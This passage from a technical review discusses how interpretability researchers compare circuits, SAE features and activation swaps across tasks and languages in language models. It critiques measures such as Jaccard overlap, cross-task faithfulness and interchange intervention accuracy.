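*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025; journal version 2026) examines this problem. It compares formal tasks, which concern the form of language (e.g. subject–verb agreement), with functional tasks, which require abilities like reasoning or factual knowledge (e.g. naming a country's capital). The human brain appears to handle these two kinds of ability in different regions, although neuroscientists dispute how sharp the division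 is.

In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, circuit overlap barely distinguished formal tasks from functional ones. Median Jaccard similarity was 0.15 between formal tasks, 0.11 between functional tasks and 0.11 between the two groups. Cross-task faithfulness distinguished them better, with a median of 0.11 between formal tasks, 0.14 between functional tasks and only 0.01 or 0.05 between the groups, depending on which group's circuits were tested on the other's tasks. When Hanna and colleagues clustered tasks by which circuits worked on them, all the formal tasks fell into one cluster. Median faithfulness was still very low within each group, so most circuits worked poorly on other tasks, even those in the same group.

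Within each model, every circuit included all the MLPs, and nearly all the connections common to every task ran from one MLP to another. Hanna and colleagues call this shared part an "MLP backbone". It extended through all the layers, although they had considered whether it might be an early stage that processes the input.

Removing the shared part cut each circuit to half its size or less, but median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. These figures cannot both be right if Hanna and colleagues removed only the connections common to all circuits. Two circuits of 100 connections that share at least 50 have at most 150 different connections between them, so their overlap is at least 50/150, or 0.33. The researchers presumably removed a larger set, such as all connections to or from the shared MLPs.

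Jaccard similarity can barely change even when the number of shared connections falls sharply. Suppose two circuits share 11 of the 100 connections found in either. If removing the backbone takes out 50 of the 100, including six shared ones, five of the remaining 50 are shared. More than half of the shared connections are gone, but the similarity has fallen only from 0.11 to 0.10. The change in Jaccard similarity after removing a common part is therefore, on its own, a poor measure of that part's importance.

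Li and Subramani used ablation to test how specific circuits are to their tasks. They found circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models. They then compared how much accuracy on a task fell when they ablated its own circuit with how much it fell when they ablated the other tasks' circuits. For circuits of attention heads and MLPs found with integrated gradients, the average difference was only 0.7 percentage points. So if ablating the addition circuit lowered accuracy on science questions, that would be weak evidence that the model adds when it answers them, because ablating almost any circuit of this kind would lower accuracy by a similar amount.

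In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant tokens whatever the task was. Earlier studies interpreted reused attention heads as evidence of a shared algorithm, but Li and Subramani object that those studies did not distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs.

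Addition was a partial exception. In pairwise comparisons, ablating the components that belonged only to the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the components outside the overlap reduced accuracy on other tasks at least about as much as on the task itself. Components outside the overlap are therefore not necessarily specific to the task.

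Circuits made of smaller units are more specific to their task. With neurons as the units, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B were about as specific as circuits of neurons. But circuits of these small units varied greatly from one example of a task to the next. Components that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up 88.6% of the circuit for one example when the components were heads and MLPs, but 3.9% when they were neurons. Two tasks can therefore appear to share nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on the size of the unit.

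### Tasks with the same answers

Ablating components chosen on one task can also harm another because both tasks use the same answer words. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) gives an example with two tasks that both use the answers "yes" and "no".

For one task, they gave the small model Pythia-410M long sequences of the letters B and C. They varied how often each letter occurred and measured how the model's preference between "yes" and "no" changed, although neither answer was correct. They selected eight attention heads that strongly influenced this change. The other task used 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed". The model had to say whether more reports supported one state than the other, and it was right 77.2% of the time.

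Ablating the eight heads chosen on letters reduced accuracy on the reports by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating eight random heads from the same layers reduced it by 0.8 points, and ablating eight heads chosen on the reports reduced it by 15.2. Guessing would be right half the time, so the 8.2-point drop is about 30% of the accuracy above chance.

This shows that the heads affect both tasks. They may help weigh evidence, whether from letters or reports, or they may help the model write "yes" or "no" after other components have weighed it. Li and colleagues say their results cannot distinguish these explanations. The second is plausible because they intervened on the heads only at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

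There is some evidence that the heads' effect depends on the answer words. In a separate test on letters, Li and colleagues selected heads using the answers "various" and "successful". Ablating these heads removed 77% of the effect of letter counts when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Ablating heads selected for "cat" and "dog" removed 64%. If the original heads only processed the letters, changing the answer words should have made much less difference.

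Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing tasks with different answers, as Kisako and colleagues did with sums in digits and words, or by scoring only the part of the output where the tasks differ. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) took the second approach in *Circuit Compositions*, using a small model trained to edit strings. Its copy task turns "A B C" into "A B C", and its echo task turns it into "A B C C". A circuit that could only copy would get three of the four echo tokens right, so an average over all tokens would make transfer look strong. Mondorf and colleagues therefore also measured faithfulness at only the positions where the two tasks' correct outputs differ, which in this example is the final "C".

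### One circuit, two mechanisms

The complete model has a faithfulness of 1 on every task, but this doesn't show that it performs all tasks in the same way. Similarly, a smaller circuit can be faithful on two tasks because it contains a separate mechanism for each.

Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing addition with entity binding, a task that required the model to remember which object was in which box. They looked for a circuit for each task alone and then for a single circuit using an equal mixture of prompts from both. Each circuit consisted of the top 5% of connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

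| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, even though neither single-task circuit worked on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. So the search had mostly combined parts of the two existing circuits rather than finding a new mechanism that served both tasks.

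The same thing can happen without deliberate mixing if a dataset contains examples that a model handles in different ways. A circuit found on that dataset may transfer to another task because of a mechanism that the model uses on only some of the examples. This also makes one-way transfer harder to interpret. The Hypernymy circuit in GPT-2 small might contain the mechanism for naming countries because the model needs it to name categories, or the circuit might be large enough to contain most of that mechanism by chance.

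The test itself can make a circuit effectively larger than its reported size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared two tests of circuits for a copying task. One kept only the connections that the search had selected. The other kept every outgoing connection from each component where a selected connection started, and this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A high transfer score is therefore much more informative when researchers keep only the selected connections, as Kisako and colleagues did.

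Even a small circuit that passes this stricter test in both directions may do different things in the two tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, a connection between two MLPs carries a vector of 2,304 numbers. It might carry the size of a number in one task and the grammatical number of a noun in another, and leaving the connection intact would preserve both. The MLP that receives the vector could also use different neurons for each task. A shared method of addition would naturally explain why circuits transfer between sums in digits and sums in words, but the same connections could also carry "12" and "twelve" in different forms to neurons that process them separately. Distinguishing these possibilities requires moving the activations themselves from one task to the other.

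## Swapping activations between tasks and languages

If a feature does the same job in two tasks, its value in one should be able to replace its value in the other without disturbing the output. A feature that passes this test is interchangeable. Suppose a model solves the same problem in French and in German, and in both solutions a feature represents that 12 eggs are left. Copying the feature's value from the German run into the French one should leave the French solution unchanged. If the feature meant something different in German, the copied value would probably disrupt the solution. Cross-task faithfulness tests only whether the same connections matter in both tasks, whereas swapping activations tests the values that pass through them.

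### How a swap works

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, apply this test to SAE features. They copy values from one run of the model, the donor, into another, the target:

1. Run the model on both texts and record the residual stream at a chosen layer and token in each.
2. Encode both vectors with the same SAE and find the features that are active in both.
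3. In the target's list of features, replace the strengths of these shared features with the donor's strengths, and leave the other features alone.
4. Decode the altered list and add back the reconstruction error, which is the part of the target's original vector that the SAE failed to rebuild.
5. Insert the result into the target run, let the remaining layers process it, and compare the next-token probabilities with the original ones.

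Suppose three features have strengths of 3, 1 and 0 in the target and 2, 0 and 4 in the donor. Only the first is active in both, so only it takes the donor's value, and the target's strengths become 2, 1 and 0. With the reconstruction error added back, the residual stream changes by exactly (2 − 3)d₁ = −d₁, where d₁ is the first feature's direction. Otherwise, the error would be counted as an effect of the swap.

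Bogdanov and Huang measure the disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new probabilities, which is zero if the two are identical. With two possible tokens, the divergence is about 0.04 if the more likely one falls from 90% to 80%, and about 1.6 if it falls to 12%. They divide the divergence by the number of features swapped to compare layers that share different numbers of features.

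### The same problems in six languages

The texts were solutions to grade-school math problems. Five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters attempted each problem in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Bogdanov and Huang kept only the problems that a model had solved in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202 per model.

They trained an ordinary SAE and a contrastive SAE at each of 78 combinations of model and layer. The contrastive SAE had an additional objective that rewarded it for producing similar features whenever two texts solved the same problem. If similar features are interchangeable, the contrastive SAE should have a lower disturbance per shared feature. The table shows how often it did. The gain in similarity is the average increase in centered kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the geometry of two sets of activations matches.

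| Model | Active features shared, ordinary SAE | Gain in similarity | Layers with less disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |

Similarity rose at nearly every layer, but the disturbance fell at only 39 of the 78. Llama had the largest gains in similarity, up to 0.67 at one layer, yet the disturbance rose at most of its layers. Greater similarity between two languages' features therefore does not reliably show that the features can replace each other.

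Gemma's zero comes from a comparison between two SAEs, so it doesn't rule out that Gemma's features are interchangeable. With the ordinary SAE, the disturbance per shared feature averaged 0.014 at the 17 layers with the most sharing (16 of them Gemma's) and 0.012 at the 37 layers with the least. But the total disturbance was 1.58 in the first group and 0.20 in the second, because a swap in Gemma replaces about 114 feature strengths and a swap in Llama about seven. Dividing by the number of features doesn't make such different swaps comparable. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits, so if all the swapped features push the output in the same direction, twice as many features cause about four times the disturbance.

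Where Bogdanov and Huang measured the output also limits what their results show. They recorded the next-token probabilities at the end of the reasoning, where the next token normally opens a fixed-format answer block and is not the answer itself. A small change in these probabilities therefore shows that the model still moves on to its answer, but not that it would give the same number. The features most consistently shared across languages fit this reading. Many were active on the period or colon that ends the reasoning, and one on the verb that introduces the answer ("is", "ist", "es").

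A large disturbance to the output is also ambiguous. Bogdanov and Huang matched positions by counting back from the end of each solution, but the 200th token from the end may belong to one step of the French solution and another step of the German one. Swapping features between different steps could disturb the output even if the model computes each step the same way in both languages.

Some of the results also depend on how the activations were scaled. The SAEs were trained on rescaled activations but received raw ones during the swaps. Bogdanov and Huang repeated the test with rescaled activations at six layers, and the other SAE did better at three of them (two in Phi and one in Llama). The result stayed the same at both Qwen layers. The repeated test produced no valid swaps for Gemma.

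### Features that can take any value

The obvious weakness of this test is that a swap won't affect the prediction if no later component uses the feature, whatever the feature represents. The same is true if the feature matters only elsewhere in the text. Bogdanov and Huang made some swaps hundreds of tokens before the end, where they could affect the final prediction only through attention.

The same-language control does not help, because it replaces a run's activations with identical ones and so changes nothing. Swapping activations between two independent German solutions to the same problem would have shown how much disturbance to expect when the language stays the same.

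Their other two controls are more useful. One takes the donor from a different problem in the same donor language. The other takes the right donor but shuffles its strengths among the shared features. A swap passes if it disturbs the output less than the control does. Across seven layers and both types of SAE, it passed 12 of 14 comparisons with a different problem and 13 of 14 with shuffled strengths. These totals conceal three very different patterns, which appear in the disturbance per shared feature:

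| Model, layer and SAE | Same problem | Different problem | Shuffled strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, layer 29, contrastive | 0.0044 | 0.0071 | 0.0111 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 21, ordinary | 0.0088 | 0.0081 | 0.0645 |
| Phi-3-mini, layer 3, contrastive | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |

The Qwen features behave as the interchangeability hypothesis predicts. Shuffling their strengths more than doubles the disturbance, and activations taken from a solution to the same problem cause less disturbance than activations from a solution to a different one.

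In Gemma, shuffling increases the disturbance sevenfold, so the features have a substantial effect. But activations from a different problem work as well as activations from the same one. This may be because the shared features typically have similar strengths in any math solution. Bogdanov and Huang offer a similar explanation, that Gemma shares about 90% of its active features whatever the problem is.

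The Phi features pass both controls, but only by 0.0001. Replacing their activation strengths with those from the same problem, another problem or each other has almost no effect, as would happen if the features were inert. Counting passes gives this result the same weight as Qwen's much clearer one.

Ablation would help distinguish these cases. Suppose ablating the shared features causes a disturbance of 2.0, while swapping their values between languages causes a disturbance of 0.1. The output then depends heavily on the features, and the other language's values preserve nearly all of the features' contribution. If ablation also causes a disturbance of only 0.1, the swap provides almost no evidence about what the languages share. Bogdanov and Huang did not ablate the features.

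### Arithmetic in symbols, code and words

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, combine a swap with an ablation that would rule out units that have no effect on the output. They gave Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models the same calculations as symbolic expressions, Python code and word problems, all with single-token answers. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the second half of Llama-3-8B by how much patching each one changed the answer, and took the neurons near the top of all three lists. For addition, this left 784 neurons.

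A knockout test replaced only the shared neurons' activations with averages from other calculations. Performance dropped sharply in all three formats, whereas replacing the activations of an equal number of random neurons had little effect. A keep-only test instead replaced the activations of all the other neurons in these layers. Keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction, but multiplication and division required more neurons. All attention heads and the whole first half of the model remained intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient only in combination with these parts.

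Naganna and colleagues looked for calculations that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of failed symbolic additions and subtractions, whether the activations came from code or a word problem. It corrected 80–85% of multiplications. For division, it corrected about 90% when the activations came from a word problem, but results varied more when they came from code. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost nothing. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from differences in the activation of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

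They also checked whether the shared neurons keep the same function across formats. Earlier work had found that Llama models do arithmetic with many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result between 300 and 400 or an operand ending in 5. For addition, 54% of the labeled shared neurons had exactly the same types of pattern in all three formats, compared with about 5% after shuffling the labels. For the other three operations, 20–25% did, compared with 1–2% after shuffling. The functions match far more often than chance would explain, but for those three operations most of the neurons gained or lost at least one type of pattern from one format to another.

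### Does the swap just carry the answer?

The repair rates may be high simply because late neurons carry the donor run's correct answer into the failed run. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that copying a model's entire last state has the same effect as replacing its entire input. In Naganna and colleagues' experiment, this would repair 100% of the failures by definition, even if the two formats shared no computation until the last layer. A rate of 97% shows that a small set of neurons carries most of the information needed for the repair, but not that these neurons perform the addition.

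Two details support this explanation. First, a linear classifier could read the answer from the residual stream more than half the time from layer 19 onward. The swap covers layers 16 to 31, so most of the copied activations come from layers where the answer is already available. Second, about 79% of the neuron labels for symbolic addition concern only the result, such as its size or last digit. A neuron that is active when the result ends in 5 could be computing that digit or passing it on.

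Three comparisons help to separate the possibilities. Suppose the model gets "36 + 59 =" wrong. The first comparison copies the shared neurons' activations from a matched donor, a word problem with the same numbers. The second copies them from a mismatched donor, a word problem with other numbers, such as 48 + 31. The third copies the activations of random neurons instead of the shared ones.

| What the shared neurons supply | Matched donor | Mismatched donor | Random neurons |
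|---|---|---|---|
| The donor's answer | 95 | 79 | No repair |
| A general signal to add | 95 | 95 | No repair |

Only the mismatched donor can distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same results for the matched donor and the random neurons. Naganna and colleagues define all three conditions but describe results only for matched donors and random neurons. The random-neuron results show that the choice of neurons matters, but that was not the main doubt.

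An answer of 79 would not show which components had calculated it. The shared neurons might have added 48 and 31 during the donor run, or they might have received the sum from other components, because copying a component's output also copies the results of earlier computation. To test what the neurons compute, a researcher has to change their inputs and let them process those inputs in the target run. The keep-only test lets the neurons process the target's own input, so it is better evidence of a shared role than the repair rate. But neurons that only amplified an answer from the attention heads could also pass it. Limiting the swap to layers 16 to 18, where the classifier still gets fewer than half the answers right, would reduce this problem.

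### An early case of reuse

An earlier experiment raises a similar difficulty. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and it should name Matthew as the recipient. In the second, it reads a list of three colored objects and should give the color of one of them. The circuits for the two tasks contained 32 attention heads in total and shared 25 of them (78%). Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to decide which earlier word to copy.

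The main difference was in three "inhibition" heads. In the first task, they stopped later heads from copying the repeated name. They were also active in the color task, where they attended to the colors without favoring the wrong ones. Replacing their activity there slightly increased the model's preference for the right color. Anyone who looked only at activity would have counted these heads as shared, although they helped in the first task and slightly hurt performance in the color task.

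GPT-2 Medium chose the right color only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues then made the inhibition heads, and a fourth head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, attend to the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. They set the attention by hand instead of copying it from the first task, so the experiment did not test interchangeability. The intervention also indirectly gave the model the answer, because it marked two colors as wrong and the model always chose one of the three.

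When Merullo and colleagues redirected the inhibition heads, the later heads that copy words paid less attention to the wrong colors and contributed about three times as much to the correct answer. The first task's circuit predicts both changes, so the link between inhibition and copying works in both tasks, even though the model does not use it properly in the second.

### Exchanging parts of a question across languages

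Lindsey and colleagues used prompts in different languages that asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small", and changed one part of the question while leaving the others in place. In the French and Chinese prompts, they suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features found with an English prompt, and the model answered with a synonym in French or Chinese. In a second experiment, they replaced the size features on the word "small" with heat features from an English prompt containing "hot", and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt. In a third, they changed only the language features, and the model gave the same answer in another language.

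These results are much stronger evidence of shared computation than overlap is. A feature from English changed the answer to a French prompt as expected from its label, and the answer was still in French. The model must be able to combine the operation from English with the French operand and output language.

However, the synonym experiment has the same weakness as a matched donor. The English donor prompt also asked about "small", so its features might have carried the idea of "little" instead of the operation of finding a synonym. Using synonym features from a prompt about "hot" would distinguish these possibilities, since the operation should still produce a synonym of "small". This objection applies less to the second experiment because it made the change on the operand, in early layers, well before the final token where the antonym features are active.

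The first experiment also needed unnaturally strong features. The model switched from antonyms to synonyms only when the synonym features were at about four times their strength in the original prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues used six times. The required strength was about the same in all three languages, including English, so a mismatch between languages is unlikely to explain why extra strength was needed. The chosen features may represent only part of the operation.

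How strongly replacement features must be activated to change a model's answer can be informative. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and replacing the Texas features with those for California produced "Sacramento". Features for places that were not US states had to be activated more strongly, and the researchers suggest that they fit less naturally into the model's mechanism for answering this question.

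Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained SAEs on two 8-billion-parameter models. They found features for grammatical concepts that were active in many languages, and confirmed by intervening on them that they affect the models' output. If changing a feature has a similar effect in several languages, this shows that the output in each language depends on the feature, but it is weaker evidence of shared computation than successfully swapping the feature's values between two languages.

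In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) swapped the features in a model's last layers that identify a language. They set the original language's features to zero and added those of another language, with strengths taken from a translated prompt. The right word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking of next tokens. To make it the top prediction, they usually had to change other features as well or try several strengths. This suggests that the languages share much of the preceding computation, but changing the language features is not always enough to translate the result. Most of their models were small, with 68 or 178 million parameters.

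### Comparing a network with an algorithm

A swap is more informative when the researcher can predict an output that neither run would have produced. Suppose a model adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. The target prompt is "2 + 3 + 4 =" and the donor prompt is "6 + 1 + 5 =". If a researcher copies only the intermediate sum from the donor, the model should add the donor's 7 to the target's 4 and answer 11. The target's own answer is 9 and the donor's is 12, so copying the donor's answer could not produce this result. If the target prompt posed the same problem in words, an answer of 11 would show that the model can use an intermediate sum from symbols to finish a calculation in words.

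This is an interchange intervention, in which the researcher makes the same replacement in a network and in a simple algorithm and compares their outputs. If the outputs agree for every possible intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers test a sample of interventions and report the share for which the outputs agree, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

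The test is much stricter than checking whether the network gets the right answers. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger et al., 2023) describes a small network that is correct on every input but gives a different output from the algorithm after an interchange. The algorithm is therefore not an abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment, which assigns the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. Another alignment might still succeed. The paper's method, distributed alignment search, looks for one by training one or more directions so that swapping activations along them makes the network produce the algorithm's output.

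An experiment can show that two tasks share a computation only if the same alignment works in both. If separate searches found the intermediate sum in layer 12 for symbols and in layer 20 for words, both tests could succeed even though the model had two different mechanisms.

### When a successful swap misleads

Training a direction to produce the desired output can create an effect that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain this using two properties of an activation. One property differs between the two prompts, but no later component uses it. The other can change the output but is dormant because it has the same value in both prompts.

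Suppose the activation is (1, 0) in the donor run and (−1, 0) in the target run, and the later layers use only the second number. Copying the whole donor activation into the target run has no effect, because the second number is 0 in both. Suppose the patch instead copies only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The donor's component is 1/√2 and the target's is −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the target, giving (0, 1). The output changes because the second number is now 1, a value it had in neither run.

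Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a layer of a model that did the task with the two names. Patching along it changed which name the model chose, although earlier work had found that the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They expect the problem to be common in the hidden layers of MLPs, where many directions have no effect on the MLP's output, and less common in the residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute whether the direction uses a dormant pathway.

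Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing the learned swap with a swap of the whole state at the same place, a simple check that does not depend on settling this dispute. In the example, swapping the whole state leaves the second number unchanged, while the diagonal swap changes it by +1 and a swap along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, changes it by −1. In general, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of swapping the whole state, so if one part has a larger effect than the whole, the others must change the output in the opposite direction.

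Swapping learned directions often has a larger effect than copying the whole state. On one benchmark, distributed alignment search typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested fourteen models and found that the training objective caused most of this excess at the models' last state. Most of it disappeared when they trained the directions to match the effect of copying the whole state instead of making the desired answer as likely as possible. A larger effect is therefore not evidence that a learned direction has isolated a variable more cleanly.

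SAE features are less prone to this problem because they are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, without regard to the effect of a swap. But researchers can reintroduce it by searching a large dictionary for the features whose swaps have the greatest effect. It is still worth comparing the result with that of swapping the whole state.

The search can also be too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the function that translates between them can be arbitrarily complicated. If a layer still contains enough information to identify the input, such a function can compute the algorithm's intermediate value from that layer, even if the network never does. If the layer's activations can also produce every possible output, the function can choose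 an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The researcher would then be attributing to the network a computation that the translation function performs.

This can also happen in practice. With nonlinear translations, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the two-name task in language models with random weights, even though these models cannot do the task. Restricting the translation to linear functions avoids the proof's conclusion, but Makelov's example is linear and still misleading. The restriction also excludes any information that a model represents nonlinearly.

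A random network is therefore as useful a baseline for swaps as for overlap. Researchers can also check for shared computation by comparing two tasks, much as cross-decoding does in brain imaging. For example, they can fit the translation on symbolic sums alone, then use it unchanged to move intermediate sums into word problems.

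## What low overlap shows, and what overlap predicts

Low overlap between the features or components found for two tasks does not establish that the model handles the tasks separately, though researchers draw that conclusion. A model can use one mechanism for both tasks even when the researcher's two lists of components barely match, so the inference is no safer than inferring shared computation from high overlap. Overlap can still be informative, and in arithmetic it helps predict which problems a model will solve.

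### How overlap can miss a shared mechanism

Most comparisons list only the components above a cut-off, such as the top 1% by importance. Suppose a feature is active on 95% of the examples of one task and 85% of the examples of another. A 90% cut-off would list it for only the first task. Hoang and colleagues found no overlap between the features they selected for in-context tasks, such as copying, and those they selected for recalling a city's country. They caution that this result for the selected features does not imply that the whole dictionary divides the same way.

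Measurement error lowers overlap further. Suppose two tasks depend on exactly the same components, and a separate search for each task finds a fraction r of them. Both searches find r² of the components and at least one finds 2r − r², so

J = r² / (2r − r²) = r / (2 − r)

If each search finds half of the components, the Jaccard similarity is 0.33, although the true value is 1. If each finds a quarter, it is 0.14.

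Feature splitting and differences between training runs can also hide shared computation, especially if researchers train a separate SAE for each task. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that SAEs trained with different random seeds overlapped less when their dictionaries were larger.

Jaccard similarity also weights every component equally, although Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few connections may account for much of the effect in several tasks. Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each, and the five they share account for 60% of the effect in both. Their Jaccard similarity is 5/195, or 0.03. A weighted version adds up the smaller of each connection's two weights and divides by the sum of the larger ones, which gives 0.6/1.4, or 0.43.

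An overlap score should therefore be compared with a ceiling, the score that two samples of the same task would produce, as well as with a chance level. When Rai and colleagues compared circuits for variants of a single task, the average overlap ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and how the variants differed. A score of 0.4 for two different tasks would fall within that range.

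### Different circuits for the same task

Bayat Makou and colleagues show how much circuits can differ without clearly differing in what they do. In their main task, the model had to copy a word that had appeared earlier in a random sequence. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. For each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, they drew three sets of words and searched for a circuit using each set.

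In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.366 for circuits from different bands and 0.385 for circuits from the same band. The difference is statistically reliable (95% interval 0.008 to 0.030) but tiny compared with the variation from one search to the next. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different routes.

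Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the connections that appeared in every band's circuit and added those found in only one band. If these extra connections were specialized, they should have helped mostly on their own band. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 on the others. The researchers also swapped the model's internal state between bands, which worked as well as swapping it within a band. This is weaker evidence because the swap worked best at layer 21 of 24, where the copied state may already contain the answer.

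These results would mean little if the method could never detect separate mechanisms, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tested it on small transformers trained on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy from the prompt or ignore it and give an answer memorized during training. The table compares the two experiments. "Transfer" is how much a condition's own connections help in the other conditions, as a share of how much they help in their own.

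| Conditions compared | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and common words (Pythia-1.4B) | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |
| Copying and memorized answers (six small models) | 0.789 | 0.211 | −6% |

Overlap between conditions is low in both rows. In the second row, unlike the first, it is much lower than the overlap within a condition, and transfer fails.

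### What would show separate computation

An experiment that finds no sharing has often just measured too imprecisely to detect it. Suppose that ablating a feature clearly impairs task A but lowers accuracy on task B by only 2 percentage points. If the standard error is 3 points, the 90% confidence interval for the drop in B runs from −2.9 to 6.9, so the feature could easily matter in B. If the standard error is 1.5 points, the interval runs from −0.5 to 4.5. Neither result is significant, but the second excludes a drop of 5 points or more.

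An equivalence test makes this reasoning explicit. The researcher decides in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, and concludes that the effect is negligible only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the effect lies within that limit. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not run such a test on their frequency bands, but they do report the sensitivity of their transfer test. Depending on the model, it had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for a circuit's own band, so it could have missed a smaller specialization.

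A significant effect in one task and a nonsignificant effect in another also does not by itself show that the tasks differ. In a second experiment, on subject–verb agreement, Bayat Makou and colleagues found a significant advantage for a circuit's own band under one kind of ablation but not under another. When they compared the two ablations directly, the difference was not significant (p = 0.22).

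Even when ablating some components really does impair task A and spare task B, the reason may be that A is more fragile and suffers from almost any damage. A double dissociation, in which a second ablation impairs B and spares A, rules out this explanation. The patients who can do arithmetic despite severely impaired grammar provide half of a double dissociation. The other half would be patients with intact grammar who cannot do arithmetic.

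Six of the seven small transformers that had learned both rules showed a full double dissociation. Ablating the attention heads in the last three of their four layers impaired copying but spared the memorized answers, while ablating the MLPs in those layers did the opposite.

A double dissociation shows that each task needs something the other does not, but the tasks may still share the step that matters most. For example, a model might read numerals with one set of neurons and number words with another, and send both to a single mechanism for addition. Ablating the first set would impair only sums in digits, and ablating the second would impair only sums in words. The model would show a double dissociation even though it adds the same way in both tasks.

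### Spatial reasoning in three languages

In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) infer separate computation from low overlap. They gave language models three kinds of spatial problem in English, Chinese and Arabic: working out where one object is relative to another, tracking which way someone faces after several turns, and calculating a position after a series of movements. They trained SAEs on the models' activations and compared the features.

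An and colleagues found 12–18% overlap between the three kinds of problem, and take this as a sign that the problems rely on largely distinct features. They found partial sharing between languages when they ranked features by how often they were active, but substantially less when they ranked them by causal attribution, a gradient-based estimate of each feature's effect on the output. They conclude that similar behavior in different languages arises from different internal pathways.

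An overlap of 12–18% is hard to interpret without a chance level or a ceiling. The spatial features typically made up 3–5% of all features. Two random sets of that size from one dictionary would have a Jaccard similarity of about 2%, so 12–18% could be several times the chance level.

But the feature sets may come from different SAEs. An and colleagues report SAE quality separately for each task and language, which suggests that they trained a separate SAE for each. They do not explain how they matched features between SAEs. Each SAE had about 115,000 features and was trained on at most 420,000 tokens, fewer than four per feature. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAE features can still be unstable after millions of training tokens, so two SAEs trained on so little text might share few features even if both were trained on the same English problems.

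Overlap could also be lower under causal attribution even if the model uses the same mechanism in each language. The most frequent features tend to be general ones that are active in any language, and attribution removes that source of overlap. Attribution is also noisier than frequency, and noise lowers overlap. Splitting the English problems into two halves and comparing their top features by attribution would show how much of the drop comes from noise.

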